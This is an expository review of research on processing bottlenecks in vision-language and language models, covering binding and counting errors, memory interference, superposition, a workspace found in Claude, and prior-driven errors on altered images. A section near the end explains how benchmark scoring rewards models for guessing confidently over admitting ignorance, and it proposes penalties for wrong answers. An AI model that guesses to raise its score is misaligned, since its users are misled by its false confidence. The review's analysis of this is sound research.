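Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, gave versions of these tests to four VLMs: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. All four always found a green circle among red ones, even with 50 distractors. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90 per cent of the time with five objects and much less often in crowded pictures. They counted up to five objects well, but their accuracy dropped sharply from six onwards. Four text-to-image programs, including DALL-E 3, had similar trouble producing six or more animals or foods on request.

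Campbell and colleagues compare these results to human vision under time pressure. The comparison is loose, because the prompts told the models to describe every object before answering, which a hurried person has no time to do. Describing the objects apparently didn't make the models examine them one by one.

Asking the models to list every object in a picture gave better evidence that binding was the problem. In a picture with a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, one pair shares a colour and another shares a shape, so a viewer who mixes up the features may report a yellow X. The models made more errors when pictures had more triplets like this, and also when they had more objects.

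The counting results fit this explanation less well. The models counted worst when all the objects had the same colour and shape, and best when every object was different. But combining the colour of one red square with the shape of another can't produce an object that isn't there. Identical objects are hard because the system has to keep similar items apart, which is closer to the confusion of red with orange in the theorem on generalisation and identification. Different colours and shapes also make it easier for a model to list objects in words without repeating or missing any.

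Campbell and colleagues also tried dividing a picture into parts. The models saw three pairs of objects and had to decide which of two pairs matched the third, for example in having the same shape but different colours. Giving each pair its own image raised GPT-4v's accuracy from 91 to 99 per cent, and its accuracy at naming all the objects' features from 85 to 100 per cent. Gemini named every feature correctly even in the undivided picture, but chose the right pair only 56 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent after the division. Guessing would succeed half the time, so Gemini's main difficulty was comparing the pairs rather than binding.

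### Shared codes and attention to the wrong objects

Vision-language models have ways to keep each object's features together. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that the models use an object's position as a tag, whatever the object is, and traced binding errors to failures of these tags.

In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested whether shared codes caused such errors. They showed Qwen2.5-VL four letters in four colours, one at a time, and compared its internal codes for the 16 combinations. If the network reuses its features across combinations, its code for a red L should be somewhat similar to its codes for a red T and a green L. If it has a separate code for each combination, its code for a red L should be no more similar to its code for a red T than to its code for a green H. The measured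 similarities correlated at 0.93 with the first prediction and 0.63 with the second.

A purely shared code would also produce the correlation of 0.63, so that figure doesn't support separate codes. Suppose that two codes have a similarity of 1 if they are for the same combination, 0.5 if their combinations share one feature, and 0 if they share none. This pattern correlates at 0.63 with the pattern for separate codes, because each combination matches itself perfectly in both. Two other models, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3, also fitted the shared pattern better, though Gemma's correlation with it was only 0.62.

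The researchers then looked at the network's attention. A transformer contains many attention heads, and each head assigns weights to the image patches and words it can draw on. The weights add up to 1, and the head passes on information from each patch or word in proportion to its weight. When Qwen searched for one target among 49 other objects, most of the attention weight went to distractors that shared the target's colour or shape.

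Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that this interference causes the binding errors. The attention pattern alone doesn't prove this, because looking at green objects is a sensible way to find a green T. This strategy becomes a problem if the network has to answer while still combining information from many similar objects.

### Pointing to one object at a time

People avoid this mixing by attending to objects in turn. The developers of Molmo, an open VLM, trained it to do something similar in text. Before it gives the number of people in a photograph, it writes the coordinates of each person. This training didn't directly control the network's internal attention, but Haputhanthri and colleagues found that its attention moved from object to object along with the text. The match was closest in layer 19.

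To find out whether attention determined the coordinates, they took the attention pattern from the moment when Molmo pointed to object B and inserted it when the network was about to point to object A. They measured the effect with a score:

s = [L′(B) − L′(A)] + [L(A) − L(B)]

L is the strength of the network's preference for an object's coordinates before the swap, and L′ is its strength afterwards. If the swap has no effect, L′ equals L and the score is zero. A large score means that the swap shifted the network's preference from A to B. The scores peaked in layer 19, mostly because of a few attention heads that the researchers call search heads. They found similar heads in Qwen. Blocking those heads from using the image substantially reduced Qwen's accuracy, while blocking randomly chosen heads in the same way made little difference.

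The swaps also showed how Molmo tracks its progress. When the researchers made it jump ahead to a later object, it carried on from there and never returned to the objects it had skipped. When they sent it back to an earlier object, it resumed from where it had been before the swap. Molmo seems to process the objects in a fixed order and store the furthest point it has reached rather than a list of the objects it has counted, which works well unless something disturbs the order.

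In the most important experiment, copies of Qwen learned to count in one of two ways. One version gave only the number, while the other first wrote the position, shape and colour of each object. Both learned from pictures with 5 to 10 objects (6 to 10 according to the paper's appendix) and then had to count 11 to 15. The version that described each object first still counted well, but the accuracy of the version that gave only the number fell as low as 0 per cent.

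The zero exaggerates the difference in visual ability. The direct version had never given an answer above 10 in this training, so it may have learned to choose from a short list of numbers. The pointing version numbers the objects as it goes and can copy the last number. But this can't be its whole advantage, because a version that wrote the same numbered descriptions without coordinates did worse. A version that wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computing without having it name the objects, also did worse.

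The search test avoids unfamiliar numbers because the answer is always yes or no. Both versions were trained on pictures with at most one target and did almost perfectly on new pictures of that kind. When the pictures contained several targets, which should make the task easier, only the pointing version remained accurate. The direct version had probably learned a shortcut that depended on there being a single target.

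Haputhanthri and colleagues' claim that pointing eliminates binding errors is too strong for ordinary photographs. Both versions had difficulty with these even at the numbers of objects seen in training, although the pointing version did better with larger numbers. The method also needs training examples that list the correct coordinates, which are easy to generate for artificial shapes but harder to get for most visual tasks.

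### Tasks that take people longer

*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025) tested for the same weakness on a wider range of tasks. People and VLMs had to find the odd one out among six geometric figures, count up to eight shapes, and decide whether two rotated letters were identical or mirror images. The researchers used people's response times to estimate how much step-by-step work each task required. The models were less accurate where people took longer, with a correlation of −0.73 across 37 geometric concepts and −0.88 across rotation angles up to 90 degrees.

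Response time is an imperfect measure of serial processing, because people also slow down when a picture is hard to make out. Budny and colleagues say that people stayed accurate at counting by taking more time, but in their results people's accuracy fell from 99 to 70 per cent when shapes of the same colour overlapped. The models' accuracy fell from 85 to 44 per cent.

The researchers also tested whether models improved when they could work in steps. These are the results for pictures with eight shapes:

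| Correct counts | Separate, same colour | Separate, different colours | Overlapping, same colour | Overlapping, different colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 94% | 74% | 74% |
| Models answering directly | 59% | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Models told to reason in text | 71% | 78% | 6% | 18% |
| Models trained to reason | 79% | 99% | 9% | 29% |
| OpenAI's o3 with image tools | 100% | 100% | 10% | 28% |

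Reasoning in text helped most when the shapes were separate and each had its own colour, so that a model could name them one by one. Tools that crop the image removed all the errors for separate shapes. Neither method helped much when one shape covered part of another, because a model can't go through items one at a time until it has worked out where each begins and ends. For rotated letters, where a tool can turn the image, o3 was right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for people and about half for the models without tools.

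Working in steps may not explain all of the gains. The models trained to reason were different models from those that answered directly, and the results with tools come from one model and only 50 pictures in each column. Still, the perfect scores on separate shapes show that a machine can count eight of them.

### Keeping track of items in text

*Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) tested the language model GPT-3.5 on the n-back task, in which a person or model reads letters one at a time and indicates whether each matches the letter n places earlier. GPT-3.5 did poorly when n was two or three, which suggested a memory limit like a person's.

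*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) offers another explanation. Weaker models made errors consistent with comparing each letter to the wrong earlier one, such as the letter one place back when the task was two. GPT-3.5 began correctly but drifted into a different task as its errors accumulated. These models may have failed because they didn't keep to the instructions, rather than because they couldn't remember the letters.

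Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, avoided this problem by training very small transformers on only the n-back task. In networks with a single layer and a single attention head, accuracy fell as n rose. Gong and Zhang measured how widely the head spread its attention with the entropy of its weights, which is 0 bits if one letter gets all the weight and 2 bits if four letters share it equally. The total entropy rose with n, so less attention went to the relevant letter. But most networks with a second layer or extra heads scored above 95 per cent at one, two and three places back. Gong and Zhang still think the limit is inherent to transformers, because accuracy declined slightly in the larger networks too. A slight decline is weak evidence for this, because the networks were trained on only 800 sequences for each task.

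*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested full-sized language models on interference from outdated information. The models read a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: seascape", and then had to give the latest entry for each. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of updates doubled, and many of the wrong answers were earlier entries for the same category. Telling a model to forget the earlier entries hardly helped. Inserting a fake exchange in which the model had already answered a question about those entries helped much more, though accuracy still fell as updates accumulated.

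One experiment kept the stream the same and changed how many categories the model had to report, so the length of the text could not explain any difference in accuracy. Llama 4 Maverick was right nearly every time with two categories, but less than 5 per cent of the time with all 46. The two-category result shows that the model could find the latest entries among the outdated ones. Much of its difficulty therefore came from having to report many categories at once.

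Wang and Sun contrast the models with people, whose accuracy levels off as outdated items accumulate. This comparison relies on earlier memory studies rather than on tests of people doing the same task. At 400 updates per category, the stream contains 18,400 entries, which nobody could follow without notes. The task is trivial for a person or program that can keep notes, because it only requires crossing out the old entry whenever a new one arrives.

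Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave a similar test to 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus. They asked for either the first or the latest entry in each category, using the same streams for both questions. With three entries per category, average accuracy was about 94 per cent on both questions. With 300, it was 25 per cent for the first entry and 3 per cent for the latest. Every model did better overall on the first entry. In people, new material usually disrupts old memories more than the reverse, so the models' limit is not simply a copy of the human one.

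The models differed widely in how well they recalled the latest entry. On a scale combining all list lengths, with a maximum of 188, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 170, GPT-5 scored 99 and o1 scored 22. Wang and Sun had concluded that weak resistance to interference is inherent in transformers. Claude's score is evidence against this, at least for lists of up to 300 entries, since Chattaraj and Raj say that all the models they tested were transformers. *Learning to Forget* (2026) attributes the weakness to the standard attention mechanism, in which every stored item takes part in every calculation and nothing selectively suppresses outdated ones. If that is the cause, some models are able to compensate for it.

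It is less clear whether larger models resist interference better. Wang and Sun found that they do, but Chattaraj and Raj found almost no relationship between size and resistance to interference for the latest entry. However, their newer analysis relies on estimated sizes for commercial models, and it lists GPT-5 and the much cheaper GPT-5-nano at the same size.

### What working in turn costs

The results of the pointing experiment could reflect a removable fault or a trade-off between accuracy and computing. Errors on artificial shapes disappeared after better training, which suggests a removable fault. But the model also had to write much more. Each object in the search task takes about 50 characters to describe, so a model needs about 2,500 characters to establish that none of 50 objects is the target, compared with seven for the direct answer "[False]". Accuracy on new cases improved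 only with extra computing, as one would expect from a trade-off.

The readings are compatible because they make different assumptions about how much computing the model can use. If it can use more, binding errors in these tasks can be removed, provided that the training doesn't harm its other abilities, which Haputhanthri and colleagues didn't test. If it has to answer immediately, there may still be a trade-off between avoiding interference and generalising. Campbell and colleagues predicted that training a model to avoid binding errors without processing items one at a time would replace its shared codes with separate ones and make it generalise worse. The versions trained to answer immediately did generalise badly, but this could also be because they learned a shortcut. A better test would measure whether their codes had become separate.

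Deliberate thought handles one thing after another, which mainly makes a person slower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person and a machine can each check 20 objects a second. Either would need 50 seconds for a picture with 1,000 objects. But an operator can cut the picture into 1,000 pieces, one for each object, and give each piece to a separate copy of the machine. The check then takes a twentieth of a second, plus the time to cut the picture and combine the answers. This shorter wait requires more hardware, and the total amount of computing is at least as large as before. A team of people could also divide the picture, but someone would have to find and instruct each extra person.

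Dividing the work among copies of a model should also help with lists. Since Llama 4 Maverick could report two categories accurately, 23 copies could together report all 46. Each copy would read the whole stream, so the operator would pay for 23 readings. A program that keeps a table of the latest entries reads the stream only once.

Small errors still add up when a system uses copies or takes extra time. If it wrongly reports a target in 1 per cent of the objects it checks, the chance of at least one false report among 50 objects is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. Copies also help less when the task is to compare objects. Finding which two of 50 objects match may require 1,225 comparisons, and a copy that sees only one object can't make any of them. If each object has a label with the location of the next, the system has to check them in order and can finish sooner only by doing each step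 faster.

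## Measurements inside trained networks: compression, overlapping features and a shared workspace

Running many copies of a network lets a system process more at once, but each copy may still contain a bottleneck. Unlike the human bottleneck, it can't be a legacy of early nervous systems, so it must have another cause. Researchers can look for a bottleneck directly because they can read and change every number inside a trained network.

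### Do networks compress their input as they learn?

In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that training pushes deep (many-layered) networks to keep the information that predicts the answer and discard the rest, which is the goal of the information bottleneck method. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that this happens in two phases. In a short fitting phase, the layers gain information about both the input and the correct answer. In a longer compression phase, they lose information about the input but keep what they need for the answer. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this compression helps explain why deep networks handle new cases well.

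A year later, Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase in networks of ReLU units, which replace negative totals with zero, as *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recounts. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers estimate information. An ordinary trained network always gives the same output for the same input, and different inputs nearly always produce slightly different activity in a layer, so the exact activity identifies the input throughout training. To get an estimate that can change during training, researchers round the activity into bins.

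Rounding affects different units differently. The 2017 result relied on tanh units, which squeeze every total into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose a unit receives one of eight equally likely inputs (±0.25, ±0.5, ±0.75 or ±1), the bins are 0.5 wide, and training raises the unit's weight from 1 to 10:

| Unit | Measured bits, weight 1 | Measured bits, weight 10 | Exact bits, either weight |
|---|---|---|---|
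| Tanh | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| ReLU | 1.3 | 2 | 2 |

The larger weight pushes all the tanh outputs into the two end bins, so the unit seems to compress its input even though all eight outputs still differ. The ReLU outputs spread out, so the measured information rises. The tanh unit would really lose information if noise prevented later layers from detecting small differences between outputs, but a digital network can use those differences.

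Later studies complicated both positions. Gabrié and colleagues found in 2019 that ReLU networks can compress when the input includes information irrelevant to the task. According to *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), Goldfeld and colleagues showed, also in 2019, that networks don't necessarily need compression to generalise.

Whether networks compress during training is still an open question, and the answer depends partly on how compression is defined. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) accepts the original account, as does *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025), which attributes compression to random variation in the training updates. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that ReLU networks generalise well even though the standard measure shows no compression phase, and proposes a revised measure that shows one in many such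 cases.

In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) trained small networks on tasks such as estimating one quantity from two noisy cues. Instead of estimating information, they then trained separate programs to recover various quantities from the networks' internal activity. A fully compressed layer would keep only the probability of each possible answer, but these networks kept a recoded version of their inputs. The tasks were simple, but the result shows that a network can learn to use uncertain evidence without developing a bottleneck.

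### Three features in two dimensions

A network may also lack room for the features it keeps. If a layer has two units, its activity is a point on a two-dimensional plane, and the network can represent a feature as a direction in that plane. Two features at right angles don't affect each other. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

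Suppose a network has to represent dogs, boats and pianos in two dimensions. It can place the three directions 120 degrees apart, so that any two have an overlap of cos 120° = −½. To read a feature, the network measures how far the activity extends in that feature's direction:

| In the picture | Dog reading | Boat reading | Piano reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| Dog and boat | ½ | ½ | −1 |
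| Dog, boat and piano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If ReLU units then set the negative readings to zero, the network represents a dog perfectly when it appears alone. With a dog and a boat, both readings fall to half strength. With all three objects, the activity cancels out, leaving the same result as an empty picture.

This arrangement works well when features rarely occur together. If each of the three objects independently appears in 1 per cent of pictures, about 1 per cent of the pictures that contain any of them contain more than one. If each appears in half of all pictures, the figure is 57 per cent. A network without superposition would represent two of the objects perfectly and never detect the third.

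The interference arises because the network reads each feature by a simple weighted sum, not because two units can't store enough. There are only eight combinations of the three objects, so 3 bits are enough to record which are present, and two ordinary numbers in a computer can hold far more than that. A more elaborate code would avoid the interference, but later layers would need more computation to decode it.

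Large language models have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room for features. The average squared overlap between random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, so doubling m halves it. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses this to explain why larger models predict better. In the paper's simplified model, a network that stores only the most common features improves with size at a rate that depends on how common the remaining features are. If the network instead stores all the features with overlap, its error is roughly proportional to 1/m for many patterns of feature frequency.

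Four families of open language models showed strong superposition and matched this prediction. This makes interference a plausible cause of part of their error, but it doesn't rule out other causes that also shrink as models grow. If Liu and colleagues are right, making a model larger can always reduce the interference but never eliminate it. Reducing it this way takes many more weights, because doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples their number.

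### A workspace that nobody designed

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, describes a different kind of bottleneck. The brain has many specialised processes, such as those for recognising faces or keeping balance, which run in parallel without awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all these processes, so that a person can talk about it, remember it or use it in a new task. Dehaene and Naccache developed a version of the theory based on neurons. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes two signs of this workspace. Information enters it in a sudden jump called ignition, about a quarter of a second after a stimulus. Its capacity is also very limited, which would explain why people concentrating on one thing can miss another in plain view.

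In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar structure in the company's Claude language models, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They first looked for internal activity that a model could put into words. At each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activity would affect the model's tendency to produce each word in its vocabulary, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to separate a general tendency to produce a word from effects specific to one sentence. This gave a direction for every word at every layer. They call the activity that can be made by combining a few of these directions, usually 25 at most, the J-space. The name comes from the Jacobian, the mathematical term for such a table of sensitivities.

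Besides preparing what a model says, the J-space carries intermediate steps in its reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider without naming it. The direction for "spider" was active in Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the intended answer in 70 per cent of 50 similar prompts.

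Another experiment tested whether the J-space was special or just one of many places that held the same concept. The researchers used a separate method to find the model's overall pattern for each unspoken concept, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The part inside accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the pattern's variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the part outside changed the answer in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the concept's J-space activity fixed.

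Other tasks bypass the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish.

The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero, while accuracy at classifying the sentiment of a text hardly changed. Performance also fell sharply on translation and on a trivia test. These results only partly fit Anthropic's summary, which describes a loss of "higher-order cognitive functions" with fluent speech and the recall of simple facts intact.

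### How much fits in the J-space

When Gurnee and colleagues measured the capacity of the J-space, they found that about 25 word directions were typically active at once, and that together these never explained more than 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activity. The 10 per cent figure is weak evidence of a bottleneck, because a faint signal can carry many bits. The count of 25 gives a rough idea of the capacity. Choosing 25 words from a hypothetical vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 330 bits, if the strengths of the directions carry no extra information. A layer that stores 5,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 80,000 bits.

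A more direct test used lists of 80 words. After each word, the researchers counted how many words from the list ranked among the 25 strongest in at least one of the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read ranked that high, however many the model had read, and only one or two did in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 soon ranked that high, including words the model hadn't read yet. The model was apparently representing the category rather than each animal separately. When the category changed, words from the old one dropped out of the top 25 after the model had read a few new words.

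The number of active directions may overstate the capacity because, as Dehaene and Naccache point out, several words can describe one object or scene. They compare the 25 directions with the three or four items that people can usually hold in working memory. The method may also miss some of the contents, because it finds only concepts that match a single unit of the model's vocabulary. The philosopher Patrick Butlin and three co-authors make this criticism in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. The evidence that the J-space holds few unrelated ideas is good, but these two problems make the exact number uncertain.

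This limit also affects transformers differently from people, because a transformer can still look back at a word that has left the J-space. The limit applies to what the model can use at one point in its processing. It does seem to matter there, since Claude had difficulty doing multi-step arithmetic silently while holding another concept.

### Is it one workspace?

Butlin and colleagues accept that the J-space contains representations with a special role, but they find it inconclusive whether these form a single system. For example, one group might serve arithmetic and another creative writing, with separate mechanisms and little influence on each other. The J-space's broad influence could also partly result from how the researchers found it, since their method selects directions that have large effects on later output.

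There is some evidence of shared machinery. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1 per cent of attention heads in the relevant layers that were best at copying J-space activity from one position to another. When they switched these heads off, the model's success rate at reporting a concept they had planted in its activity fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Switching off random heads didn't reduce it. Butlin and colleagues would be more convinced by heads that copied the whole J-space accurately, because the scores used to select these heads are averages and could hide large gaps in what the heads copy.

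It is also uncertain whether the model shows ignition, the all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. When the researchers gave the model a blend of two country names, early layers represented the mixture in proportion. From a little over a third of the way through the network, activity switched sharply to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache see this switch as a sign of ignition, but note that a transformer mostly lacks the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain's workspace.

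Anthropic ran the main experiments on its own models, so outside checks are important. In the commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an open model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example.

None of this settles whether Claude has conscious experiences. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, where information is available for reasoning and report, from phenomenal consciousness, where there is something it is like to be in a state. Gurnee and colleagues study only access consciousness and take no position on phenomenal consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache think a full account of access would leave nothing further to explain, while Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain about experience in language models. The limit on how many ideas the model can use at once would be the same whichever view is right.

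### What training produces and what a task requires

Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible thought, which brains and machines reach independently. The J-space supports this to some extent, because it was already present after training to predict text, before Anthropic trained the model to act as an assistant. But a design that training finds need not be the only one that works, and all the models in the main experiments were transformers from one developer.

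The J-space may take much of its form from the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a language model can act only by producing words, so a word-based format is convenient for passing results between its parts. They predict that models that also generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. The workspace's small capacity might have a different cause. If many parts of the network read overlapping directions, keeping only a few directions active reduces interference, as in the example of the dog, boat and piano. The capacity would then be a trade-off that a wider network could ease.

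To find out whether the bottleneck is necessary, researchers would have to train networks of the same size on the same data and reward some for keeping more unrelated ideas active. If those networks reasoned just as well and lost no other ability, the narrow workspace would be an accident of ordinary training.

Models can already get around part of the limit by writing out intermediate steps. Suppressing the J-space hurt Claude's performance on school mathematics problems much less when Claude wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The written text then holds the intermediate results, but the model has to produce it one word at a time, and each word from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits.

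## Tests of deployed models: when expectation overrides the input, and what tools repair

A test of a finished model measures only its answers, so it can't locate a bottleneck directly. But when the picture and the model's prior lead to different answers, the test can show which one determined the model's answer. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) created such conflicts by altering familiar images.

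### A fifth leg

Vo and colleagues had an image generator add one leg to each of 91 animals, and kept only pictures that clearly showed the extra leg. They also altered logos, flags, chess sets, game boards and optical illusions, for example by giving the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five models from 2025, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures they averaged 17 per cent accuracy, and 76 per cent of their answers were those expected for the familiar versions.

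The 17 per cent average overstates how well the models did, because it includes the illusion questions. These had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would get half of them right, and the models scored 51 per cent. Without them, the average falls to 11 per cent. On the questions about animals' legs, the models scored 2 per cent.

The models also formed wrong expectations from patterns within an image. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. In 43 per cent of their answers about that cell, the models gave the number that fit the pattern, even though nobody had published these grids before. People working under time limits scored between about 45 and 96 per cent on the benchmark, so the task isn't trivial for them either.

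Some newer models do much better. In *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which used 128 questions from the same benchmark, GPT-6 Luna answered 51 per cent correctly, Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 63 per cent, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, answered 75 per cent. The mix of questions may differ from the original, but the 2025 models would have scored only 51 per cent even if every question had been an illusion. Haiku and Qwen therefore did improve on those models, while Luna's score is harder to interpret. The comparison site AnotherWrapper (2026) lists 83.6 per cent for ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro in October, but this is weaker evidence because the site only collects scores from elsewhere.

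High scores on ordinary pictures don't show that a model can identify altered ones. The 2025 models scored 100 per cent on the unaltered animals and logos just before they failed on the altered versions, so Gemini 4 Neon's 94 per cent on Roboflow's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) in November doesn't show that it would pass the same test.

### Lines and circles

In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) tested models on plain drawings. The seven tasks included judging whether two circles overlap, counting how often two lines cross, and naming the circled letter in a word. Four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 58 per cent accuracy. They had trouble when shapes overlapped or lay close together.

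*Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) explains that such drawings give a model no context or familiar facts to rely on. Expectation therefore can't account for most of these errors. One task may be an exception because it asks how many circles are in a figure like the Olympic logo, which has five.

In April 2026, Wizwand's leaderboard *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind* listed scores of 62 per cent for a version of Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters and 40 per cent for a similar-sized model from the previous generation. A small model now roughly matches the average of the leading models of 2024, but the leaderboard lists no large models.

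In many VLMs, a network called the vision encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a language model uses these to answer. Vo and colleagues trained a simple program to count the animals' legs from the encoders' output, and it was right 95 per cent of the time. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues likewise found that the encoders' output contained enough information to solve their tasks. For these pictures, then, the encoder's output would allow much higher scores than the models get, but the language model fails to use the details it receives.

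### When "four" is the better answer

Relying on the prior can still be good reasoning, as it was with the bumps and dents. Suppose that one dog picture in 1,000 shows a dog with five legs, and that a model counts the legs correctly 95 per cent of the time and always counts five when it miscounts a four-legged dog. When the model counts five, the dog is still about 53 times as likely to have four legs as five, so the model should answer "four".

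Every animal in the benchmark has an extra leg, so the pictures are out-of-distribution for a model trained on ordinary photographs. On this account, a sharper view of the legs should help by strengthening the evidence, and a warning that the picture may be unusual should help by weakening the prior.

Vo and colleagues found that telling the models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, hardly raised their accuracy. Showing them examples of five-legged animals didn't help at all. A reasoner that weighed its evidence properly would have responded to these hints, so a sensible prior can't fully explain the errors. But the prior does matter, since accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points when the researchers wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the altered picture.

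### Points for guessing

Developers also train and score models in ways that favour a confident answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) distinguish a mathematical result about training from an incentive that developers can change.

The mathematical part compares writing answers with judging them. Suppose a model has to sort statements into valid and invalid ones, from a set in which half are valid and the rest are random errors. Its error rate when it writes answers itself then satisfies:

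writing errors ≥ 2 × judging errors − (right answers / wrong answers) − calibration error

The third term compares the number of right answers to a question with the number of wrong ones. The last measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training data, and training by prediction tends to keep it small. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so a well-calibrated model that misjudges 10 per cent of statements about birthdays must write a wrong date at least 19.7 per cent of the time. For counting legs, with one right answer and five plausible wrong ones, the same 10 per cent error rate gives a minimum of zero.

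A related theorem covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't work out the ones it never saw, and the share that occur exactly once in the training data indicates how many are missing from it. If a fifth of birthdays occur only once, a model trained to imitate the data should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

These theorems don't make false answers inevitable, because a model can say "I don't know". It then no longer imitates its training text, which is why later training and scoring matter. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with any chance of success then beats admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p expects:

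p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a wrong answer loses 3 points. At 60 per cent confidence, a model's expected score from guessing is 0.6 points under the usual scoring but −0.6 under the new rule, so the model should abstain.

Changing the scoring therefore removes an incentive to guess without adding any knowledge to the model. It would help with altered pictures only if the model had low confidence in its answer. A model with full confidence that the dog has four legs would have no incentive to abstain under either rule.

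### Looking closer and counting properly

Vo and colleagues improved accuracy most by removing the background, for instance by showing the model a logo without the shoe. Average accuracy rose from 17 to 38 per cent, and the share of answers giving the familiar number fell from 76 to 35 per cent. But other wrong answers rose from about 7 to 27 per cent, as the models often miscounted once they stopped giving the familiar number.

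On some of the questions, the accuracy of three reasoning models rose to about 40 per cent as their reasoning got longer, then declined as it got longer still. The extra reasoning didn't necessarily cause the decline, since models may write more about questions they find hard.

Tools that crop images and run code on them raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini only from 23 to 25 per cent. The model used the tools on 30 per cent of questions. If they made no difference on the other questions, they added about 6 points on the ones where it used them, so infrequent use explains only part of why the gain was small. Budny and colleagues found that similar tools removed every error in counting separate shapes, but those shapes had no familiar number that a model could give instead of counting.

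Zhang and colleagues tested a wider range of repairs on Qwen3.8-27B. Their system had the model propose changes to its own instructions and inputs after studying its failures. Two proposals passed their checks. One enlarged the picture before the model processed it, and the other told the model to count what it saw and distrust the typical number. The researchers then edited the model's weights so that it behaved as if it had received this help. These are the results in per cent, with BabyVision as a test of basic visual skills:

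| Change to the model or its input | Altered images | BabyVision | Average of five other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 39.1 | 64.5 |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 75.3 | 45.8 | 67.1 |
| Zooming with the ZoomEye method | 60.4 | 31.3 | 64.0 |
| Zooming in two stages | 72.4 | 47.9 | 68.4 |
| Edit for counting only | 81.0 | 39.1 | 65.3 |
| Edit for a finer view only | 78.4 | 58.9 | 68.8 |
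| Both edits | 91.1 | 60.7 | 70.7 |

Zooming in did not reliably help, and ZoomEye made the model perform worse on the first two tests. On altered images, the two edits together improved performance by more than the sum of their separate gains, as one would expect if some questions need both a clearer view and a proper count.

A single score can combine errors with different causes, as individual pictures show. For a car with five rings in its Audi logo, the unedited model answered "four" in all ten runs. The finer view divided the logo into 84 pieces instead of 21, but the model still answered "four" every time. After the researchers added the counting edit, it answered "five" in six of seven runs. Its reasoning often cited an instruction to trust direct observation, although the request contained no such instruction.

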